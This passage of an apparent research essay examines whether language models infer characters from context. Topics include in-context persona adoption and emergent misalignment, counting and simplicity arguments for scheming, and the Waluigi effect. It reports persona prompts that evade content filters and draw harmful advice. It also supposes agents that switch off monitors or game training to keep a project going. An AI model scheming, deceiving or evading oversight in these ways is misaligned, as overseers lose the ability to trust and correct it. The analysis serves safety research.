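The method failed on other datasets from the original fine-tuning work. Putting up to 90 examples of bird names, Israeli dishes or German cities in context produced essentially no change of persona. Berczi and colleagues infer that the facts must point to a coherent character who is well represented in pretraining text. This explanation is reasonable but came after the result. It also doesn't obviously fit the bird names, since nineteenth-century writers are common in books and fine-tuning on the old names did produce such a persona.

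Another reason, suggested by the worked case, is that the single rule "use the old name for each bird" covers every example, so Occam's razor does not favor a Victorian naturalist over it. Such a rule is especially easy to infer from a list of birds in a prompt, whereas scattered biographical facts do not share one. Researchers could test this by mixing old bird names with old place names, old units and old spellings. If the narrow rule blocks the Victorian persona, a model should adopt that persona after fewer of these mixed examples.

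A prompt can change what a model writes without describing a person. Abram (2026), in *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, found that giving models five culturally loaded numbers as examples measurably shifted what they wrote next, but only if the models were sufficiently capable. Such a drift in associations need not involve the model adopting a persona.

How often a model adopts a persona also depends on how famous the person is. Sturgeon and colleagues tested 15 historical personas in Llama 3.3 70B using the same kind of biographical facts. On average, the model adopted the identity 10% of the time after six facts and 50% after 32. It adopted the identities of the more famous figures 80–100% of the time and those of the more obscure ones never. The figure of six facts is therefore specific to Hitler in one model. These results can't separate two effects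 of fame: a famous person probably has a higher prior, and the model also knows more about that person, which makes each fact stronger evidence.

A harder problem is that most of the effect in Llama did not depend on identifying a particular person, as one of their controls shows. They measured how far Llama's internal representation of truth favoured false claims that people in a persona's era believed over false claims they would have rejected. Facts about the right person produced a gap of 0.88, facts drawn at random from the other 14 personas produced 0.67, and encyclopedia facts produced about 0.35. Nobody fits details from 14 different lives, yet those details produced roughly three quarters of the full gap. The context may simply have made old-fashioned beliefs more probable. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, by contrast, only facts about the right person produced a positive gap.

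### How much of the character comes with the name

A model can call itself Hitler without acting on Hitler's values. Kim, Berczi and Ududec extended the in-context study to nine personas and 13 models, and the rate at which models identified as the persona passed 50% within three to ten facts. Models fully adopted harmless figures with almost no misalignment, but voiced the views of harmful ones at rates of up to 80%. So a long biography doesn't by itself weaken a model's safety training. An attacker could also use this approach, because content filters flagged only 3% of these inputs, compared with 24–33% for a direct instruction to the same effect.

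The opinions in these answers are a fairly weak test of values. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores adoption and value drift separately, each from 0 to 1. Adoption measures how firmly the model speaks as the persona, including when a user asks it to step out of character. Value drift measures how far its behaviour moves towards harm, including whether it still refuses dangerous requests. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 as Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books.

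| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Adoption | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 facts in context | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning with a trigger tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt giving only the name | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| System prompt that also asks for answers in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All the versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When a user asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version built from facts declined to help, while the one with the full system prompt advised turning the public against the journalists.

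A single weight on Voldemort can't explain these figures. If one weight controlled both adoption and drift, more adoption would always mean more drift, but the version with only the name had more adoption than the ordinary fine-tune and less than half its drift. The instruction to answer in character tripled the drift, which supports the objection that much in-context persona adoption is role-play. Perhaps the model gives weight both to an Assistant performing Voldemort and to Voldemort himself, and the methods divide that weight differently.

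Models also differ greatly. With the full system prompt, Llama reached an adoption score of 0.96 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.35, and facts in context had almost no effect on Claude. Berczi and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's character training makes the Assistant harder to displace. Most of their scores come from eight samples per question, and the results depend heavily on how questions are worded. One measure fell from 0.80 to zero when they replaced a leading question with an open one.

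### The case against an evil persona

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that emergent misalignment involves a persona. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they argue that it is ordinary generalisation from training data. They took 822 chat prompts that a model could answer harmfully and used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure each prompt's distance from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average got more evil answers. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Each data point averaged up to 20 prompts, so individual answers would be harder to predict.

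They conclude that these models have not acquired a general evil persona. When they made models evil with a system prompt or eight examples in context, harmfulness did not decline with distance. But they measured distance from the insecure code, which the prompted models had never seen. For the models given eight examples, the relevant distance would be from those examples.

Their main result still counts against a simple version of the persona account. In the log-odds equation, fine-tuning adds the same amount to a persona's log-odds whatever the user asks next. A decline with distance means the amount depends on the question. The persona account could still hold if the model learned when to expect the villain, as it did with the formatting tags, but then the persona prior alone wouldn't be enough to predict behaviour on a new prompt.

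Li and colleagues also found that putting the same bad content into code instead of advice cut misalignment by about half. In Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model, they found that the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but the direction from medical advice was nearly perpendicular to the one from insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. These results seem to conflict with Nadaf's finding that medicine and code share a small set of persona directions, although two perpendicular directions can belong to the same small set. They are also evidence against the idea that every harmful dataset brings out the same villainous persona.

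Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust the effect is. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misalignment appeared as expected, vanished after about 40 safe examples and did not return in the second round of risky advice. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again, so the recovery was not as deep as it had looked. Other studies that report quick recovery need the same control, including Wang and colleagues' finding that a few hundred benign examples restore alignment. Rao and colleagues call emergent misalignment brittle, but they reproduced it, and their strongest evidence concerns recovery from it.

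If a model has adopted a persona, its description of itself should match its behaviour. Earlier work found a correlation between harmful behaviour and self-assessment in emergently misaligned models. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) examines how consistent that persona is.

The criticisms weaken the claim that models infer one evil character more than the claim that they infer characters at all. Scattered harmless facts can make a model speak as a famous person and voice that person's views on other subjects. Kim, Berczi and Ududec's results with harmless figures are also good evidence that the character's content matters. The case for a persona is weaker for insecure code and bad advice, because a narrow rule fits the data and how far the behavior spreads depends on format and similarity to the examples.

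### From a character to a long-term goal

None of these experiments tracked whether a model pursued a goal over many steps. A model asked what it would do as ruler of the world can state aims without acting on them, and it may drop those aims in the next conversation.

The closest result on goals concerns the Terminator, a film robot that kills in the story set in 1984 and protects people in the one set in 1995. Berczi and colleagues gave models facts about the character and varied the year. With the 1984 setting, Llama gave evil answers about 30% of the time after 32 facts. GPT-4.1 did so 44% of the time after one fact and levelled off at 70–79%. With the 1995 setting, both models stayed between 2% and 8%. So context can select which aim a model associates with a character. But both aims come from the films, and an evil answer doesn't show that the model has a plan.

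A persona with a hidden goal is much harder to select this way, because a schemer's ordinary replies barely change the odds that it is a schemer, and only unusual acts would change them much. Suppose an agent's log shows that it once switched off a monitor, once copied a password it didn't need and once left a misleading note. Each could be a separate mistake, but a secret aim would explain them all, and AIs with secret aims are common in fiction. By the arithmetic of the worked case, five such entries could be enough. An experimenter could put them in a log that never mentions a goal, then give the agent a long, unrelated task with an opportunity to gain access or money. The control would be a log with equally serious mistakes that no single aim explains. If the agent took the opportunity only after the log of suspicious acts, and kept returning to the same aim after interruptions, a few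 narrow facts would have selected a goal as well as a way of speaking.

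## Whether simplicity and counting arguments carry over to use

Most agents' logs contain no suspicious acts. If a careful schemer and an honest assistant would have written the same text, the text is no evidence of which one wrote it, so the inference depends on the prior. The same problem arises in training, where a schemer and an honest model can earn the same reward. Some safety researchers argued that training would then favour the schemer, because so many goals lead to scheming or because a schemer's goal can be simple. Those arguments may seem to apply to a deployed model choosing between personas as well.

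### Counting goals in training

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly the period over which training pushes the model to do well. In Carlsmith's version of this example, a non-schemer that earns high reward has to want gold coins on the episode, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want almost anything beyond the episode, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because collecting coins now would help it gain the power to pursue that goal later. More goals therefore lead to high reward through scheming than in any other way, so, other things equal, training should produce a schemer.

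The argument depends on scheming being a good strategy, which it may not be. If training keeps changing a model's goals even when the model performs well, then good performance doesn't protect those goals.

The counting argument also has to get from the number of models of each kind to the probability that training produces that kind. Carlsmith's *strict* version treats every high-reward model as equally likely to come out of training. Carlsmith doubts this, because the kinds of model differ in ways that may affect which kind training produces. Similarly, if Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but nobody knows which food Bob prefers, the count is a poor guide to where Bob ate. Even a huge majority of schemers might not matter. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal that earns high reward, a ratio Carlsmith made up for illustration.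 If each step of training can at least halve the set of goals still possible, 100 extra steps would offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

Carlsmith is persuaded by a *hazy* version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so without a strong reason to think training avoids them, the possibility deserves real weight. Carlsmith calls this argument unprincipled and informal. Overall, Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat above human level, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and has gone through ordinary pretraining and RLHF on long, varied tasks.

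### The reply from overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. In one of their examples, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and practically none of those functions gets even half of the other problems right. Yet networks trained this way do generalise. Tom Goldstein and colleagues did find networks that fit the training data but fail elsewhere, by rewarding them for failing on held-out data. These networks were usually close to the good solutions that ordinary training reaches.

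Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour one. The answer then depends on how someone divides the outcomes. Dividing models into schemers and non-schemers gives scheming a probability of 50%, while dividing them by goal makes scheming nearly certain. They think the hazy version contains the same mistake in a less explicit form. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

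This defeats the strict version but weakens the worry behind it less, because an overfitted network and a schemer fail in different situations. Testing an overfitted network on new addition problems will reveal its errors, but a capable schemer will solve them correctly until it has something to gain by doing otherwise. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one reader made the related point that almost every goal is compatible with good training performance, but only for a system that can scheme. Small game-playing networks can't scheme, so their good behaviour is little guide to how more capable networks will behave.

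Another reader defended counting. More settings of the weights implement a simple function than a complicated one, so someone who counts networks instead of functions would expect the networks to generalise. A sceptic in the same discussion asked what counting adds once we weight the options by simplicity. It adds very little, as far as I can see from the replies. The people who answered mostly fell back on the claim that any reasonable weighting still favours unintended goals.

 

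### What a simple goal would save

The simplicity argument is meant to supply that weighting. Because so many goals lead to scheming, training can settle on a very simple one, which gives schemers an advantage if training favours simple algorithms. Carlsmith separates three meanings of "simple". An algorithm may be short when rewritten as a computer program, it may use few of the network's parameters, or it may just be more probable beforehand, as "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". Carlsmith calls this last sense trivial, because it makes simple hypotheses likely by definition. Belrose and Pope similarly object that simplicity can become another word for likelihood.

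Using fewer parameters is an advantage because the network can use the spare ones for other things, but a schemer probably saves very few. It has to understand honesty to fake it, so it can save only on whatever connects a concept to the model's motivation. If a model has 2^50 concepts, an efficient label for one of them takes at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, the simplest schemer would save about 50 parameters in a network of a trillion. Carlsmith guesses that the burden of a schemer's extra reasoning, such as working out why to behave well and watching for chances to escape, outweighs this saving.

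### The same argument for a context

*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general pattern.

In a counting argument, as that 2026 post describes it, a process draws from a space with many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. For a deployed model, the space is the set of personas that could have written the context.

| Step | In training | In a context |
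|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Settings of the weights | Personas the trained model can produce |
| Evidence | Reward or prediction error | The text so far |
| The tie | A schemer performs as well as an honest model | A deceptive persona would have written the same replies |
| What breaks the tie | The training prior | The persona prior |
| Outcome | One network | A probability for each persona, in each conversation |

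Let S be the set of deceptive personas and H the set of honest ones. After a context c, the odds of deception are

$$\frac{P(S\mid c)}{P(H\mid c)}=\frac{\sum_{z\in S}p(z)\,P(c\mid z)}{\sum_{z\in H}p(z)\,P(c\mid z)}$$

If every persona would have produced c with the same probability, the likelihoods cancel and only the prior weights remain. Their ratio has two factors:

$$\frac{\sum_{z\in S}p(z)}{\sum_{z\in H}p(z)}=\frac{N_S}{N_H}\times\frac{\bar p_S}{\bar p_H}$$

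The total prior weight of a set of personas is the number of personas in it times their average weight. A counting argument gives only the relative number of personas in each set. If deceptive personas outnumber honest ones by 1,000 to 1 but have on average a millionth of the prior weight of an honest one, the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against deception.

Setting the ratio of average weights to 1 works as badly for a model in use as it does in training. Countless rules fit a prompt that lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian, and nearly all of them give an answer other than "Polish" for Marie Curie. A model that weighted every rule equally would not learn in context at all. The success of in-context learning, which the Bayesian account tries to explain, is therefore evidence against applying the strict counting argument to models in use.

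Some objections to the training argument are weaker when applied to use, however. Belrose and Pope quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that a network needs a lot of resources to keep its abilities separate from its goals, so that they can serve any goal. A model of human writing needs much of this separation anyway, because it must predict skilled characters who want different things. Belrose and Pope also argue that networks are biased towards functions whose output changes little when the input does, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply on a subtle cue. But Llama changed character on a small cue without further training when it answered as Hitler only inside formatting tags.

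The outcomes also differ between training and use. Training produces one network, so if there is a 1% chance that it is a schemer, there is a 1% chance that every copy is. If the model samples from its posterior, a deceptive persona with a 1% weight appears in about one conversation in a hundred. It is almost certain to appear somewhere in a million conversations, but each appearance ends with its context unless something like a shared memory carries it into other conversations.

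### The Waluigi argument

Nardo (2023) made an argument of this kind about chatbots in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, named after Luigi's malicious double in Nintendo's Mario games. Nardo claims that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. For example, a prompt might have Alice tell Bob that he hates croissants, and Bob eagerly agree. A reader who found this on the first page of a novel might suspect a dystopia in which Bob secretly loves croissants. A model trained on many novels should also give that possibility some weight.

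Nardo offers several explanations. Rules tend to appear in text near examples of people breaking them, and stories pair protagonists with antagonists who are their opposites. Nardo also argues from simplicity that specifying a polite, honest and knowledgeable character takes a lot of information, but specifying the opposite character then takes only a little more, because the traits are the same and each is just reversed.

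This assumes that the reversal takes few bits to describe. If it takes 5 bits, the reversed character has a thirty-second of the original's weight, and if it takes 20 bits, about a millionth. The right number depends on how often characters introduced this way turn out to be frauds in the training text. Nardo concedes much of this in a note that replaces Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces something) with a measure based on the model's own prior. That comes close to Carlsmith's trivial sense of simplicity, and the argument can't be used to predict anything until someone measures the prior.

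*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* proposes an exception. If a property is simple and already common in the training data, training for it should not make its opposite easier to elicit. Helpful experts are common in text, so the Assistant may partly meet this condition.

Nardo conjectures, more boldly, that a long conversation will eventually end with the deceptive character in control. A waluigi posing as a luigi can write anything a luigi would, so polite replies never rule out the waluigi, but one hostile reply rules out the luigi for good. As evidence, Nardo cites conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and did not turn friendly again.

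### What clean turns can show

Polite replies count against a waluigi if it sometimes slips. Suppose a deceptive persona would give itself away on 2% of turns and an honest one never would. Each clean turn then multiplies the deceptive persona's odds by 0.98, so 200 clean turns multiply them by 0.98^200, or about 0.018. If the deceptive persona would never slip, clean turns leave its odds unchanged.

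| Chance of a slip per turn | Odds left after 50 clean turns | After 200 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 1.8% | Less than 0.000001% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary conversation is a much weaker filter than the training Carlsmith imagines. At a slip rate of 2% per turn, it would take about 3,400 turns without a slip to offset odds of 2^100 to 1, whereas that training would take 100 steps.

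Nardo is right that a slip is far stronger evidence than a clean turn, but the conjecture doesn't follow. Averaged across conversations, an ideal predictor's own writing doesn't change the weight on each persona. Suppose the deceptive persona starts with a weight of 5% and users write nothing that favours either persona. About 4.9% of conversations will contain a slip within 200 turns, after which the deceptive persona has all the weight. In the rest, its weight falls to about 0.09%, so the average across all conversations stays at 5%.

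A commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* set up a starker case with two programs, one that writes only 0s and one that writes 0s and 1s at random. A single 1 rules out the first program, but no string of 0s completely rules out the second. If an ideal predictor gives the two programs equal weight at the start and then writes its own digits, it will write 0s forever in half of its runs. Nardo's reasoning implies instead that it should always end up following the random program.

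The conjecture also fails if the model forgets earlier turns. Suppose it conditions on only the last 200 turns. The deceptive persona's weight then never falls below about 0.09%, so a slip will eventually occur, after about 54,000 turns on average. But the window is free of slips again after 200 clean turns in a row, which takes about 2,800 turns on average. Over a very long run, the window contains a slip about 5% of the time, which matches the persona's starting weight. The Bing conversations are weak evidence for the conjecture, because users' messages can also shift the odds and people tend to share the conversations that go wrong.

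The number of chances to scheme that a model has passed up is better evidence against a scheming persona than the number of turns it has completed. Suppose a persona always behaves well in ordinary conversation but would take 30% of its chances to acquire money or access. If the model passes up 20 such chances, the persona's odds fall to 0.08% of their starting value, while 10,000 turns spent on recipes and spreadsheets would not change them. The chances have to look real, since a schemer that suspects a test would pass them up too.

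### Weight that comes from text

A persona's weight comes from the training text and from post-training, so neither a short description nor a large number of possible goals guarantees that the weight will be large.

A famous person with a long biography may be easier to select than a simple rule. If a model gives someone a prior of 1 in 10,000, a code based on the model's own predictions uses 13.3 bits to pick that person out, however many biographies the model has learned from. The rule "answer every question with the number of letters in it" takes only a few words to state, but its prior may be far smaller because hardly any documents follow it.

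An example from Carlsmith helps separate the two priors. If training selected very hard for simple goals, a schemer might end up wanting as much hydrogen as possible, even if hydrogen never mattered in its training. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction. The persona prior should instead favour goals from stories, and when Marks and colleagues wrote an opening that implied a secret goal, Claude Opus 4 chose paperclips. This fits the persona prior better, because paperclips are a familiar goal in writing about AI but not an especially simple one, though it is a single anecdote.

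Counting arguments can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a model has learned that one AI character in 10,000 has a secret aim, and divides that probability among the possible aims. Ten aims get an average of 1 in 100,000 each, and a thousand get 1 in 10 million each. Listing more aims doesn't change the total. Training on more stories in which AIs turn out to have secret aims might raise it, but the evidence from Tice and colleagues is mixed. Filtering discussion of AI out of the training data reduced malign choices, but adding malign stories didn't increase them in situations the stories didn't cover.

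Scheming personas can matter as a group even when each has very little weight. A thousand of them, each with a weight of one in a million, have a combined weight of one in a thousand, and an auditor who looked only for the paperclip maximiser would miss nearly all of them. If they would all start by gaining access and avoiding shutdown, a context that shows these steps could also raise the weight of the whole group before it favoured any particular aim.

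However, text may provide few recognizable examples of perfect schemers. Stories about deception usually reveal it, and a real author who deceives flawlessly leaves documents that a model can't distinguish from honest ones. The schemers that a model learns from text should therefore tend to slip, or at least to think aloud about their plans, so turns without either would be evidence against a scheming persona. This is only partly reassuring, because a capable model could work out how a competent deceiver would behave without having read an example.

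Defenders of the simplicity argument can better reply that the training prior helps shape the persona prior. No text determines how the Assistant would act in a situation nobody has written about, so a bias towards simple solutions could determine this instead. Soligo and colleagues' finding that general misalignment is more efficient and stable than narrow misalignment may be an example. Simplicity could then influence how far a character's traits extend, even if fame and post-training largely determine how much weight the character has.

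### Whether a clean result in training carries over

The two priors may also be correlated, in which case a model that came out of training without scheming would be less likely to start scheming during use. Commenters debated this under Mallen's post on memetic spread, the process by which a goal passes from one session to the next through notes in memory.

One commenter argued that if long-term misaligned goals spread through memories because they are easier to find than short-sighted ones, they were probably easier to find in training too. The commenter also expected selection among text-based memories to be weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning, because the weights stay fixed and few notes could turn a well-behaved model into a schemer. On this view, if training hasn't produced a drive for power, memories are very unlikely to produce one. They are more likely to spread faults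 that developers have already seen in training, such as sloppy work and reward hacking.

According to the reply, a clean result does lower the risk, but not enough to make it smaller than the risk of scheming that begins in training. A dangerous goal could come from an ambitious task or from reflection, even if it is not easy to find. Deployment also gives a model more reason to think ahead. Almost nothing a model does in a training episode affects the world afterwards, whereas a deployed model may work on a project that later sessions will continue. For example, a model working to improve the oversight of AI might notice a way to cheat its reward. If it works honestly, further training may replace it with a version that cheats, so it has a reason to game the training in order to continue the project.

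The first commenter agreed that long-term thinking comes more naturally in deployment, but still expected text-based notes to be more benign than weight changes. Das and colleagues' later experiments don't remove that doubt, because their second agents seemed to be obeying notes more than scheming.

Both sides agree that a clean audit after training lowers the risk that memories will later turn a model into a schemer, but how much depends on why the audit was clean. The first commenter conceded that the argument is weaker if developers fought scheming hard in training and not at all in deployment. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of models are prone to scheming. Auditors would catch half of the prone models after training, and memories would later turn 10% of all prone models into schemers. Auditors would also flag 1% of the other models, and memories would turn 0.5% of those others into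 schemers. The risk from memories is then 2.4% before the audit and 1.6% after a clean one. If developers instead trained so hard against visible scheming that auditors would catch only 5% of the prone models, a clean audit would lower the risk only to 2.3%.

This correlation applies best to goals that spread because the model readily adopts them, since the same weights process every note. It applies less to goals that come from a task the model was not trained on.

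### What the argument needs to yield a probability

The prior argument carries over to use only as a claim about total weight. When a context can't distinguish deceptive personas from honest ones, the odds between them stay at the ratio of their summed prior weights. Carlsmith's 25% and Belrose and Pope's 0.1% are estimates of how likely a network is to be a schemer. They can't be used as this ratio, because an honest network can still give some weight to deceptive characters.

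To turn that ratio into the probability that a model acts on a hidden goal, researchers would need to know the total weight of the deceptive personas under the prompts a deployed agent receives, how strongly the context counts for or against those personas, and how often they would act on the goal when they had an opportunity. The result would still leave out any drive that isn't part of a persona.

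Sampling could set an upper bound on the total weight of deceptive personas. If researchers gave a model a convincing opportunity in a million fresh conversations and it never took one, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about three in a million. If deceptive personas take one such opportunity in ten, their total weight could still be up to about three in 100,000. But if they recognise every test and take none, a million clean conversations would not limit their weight.
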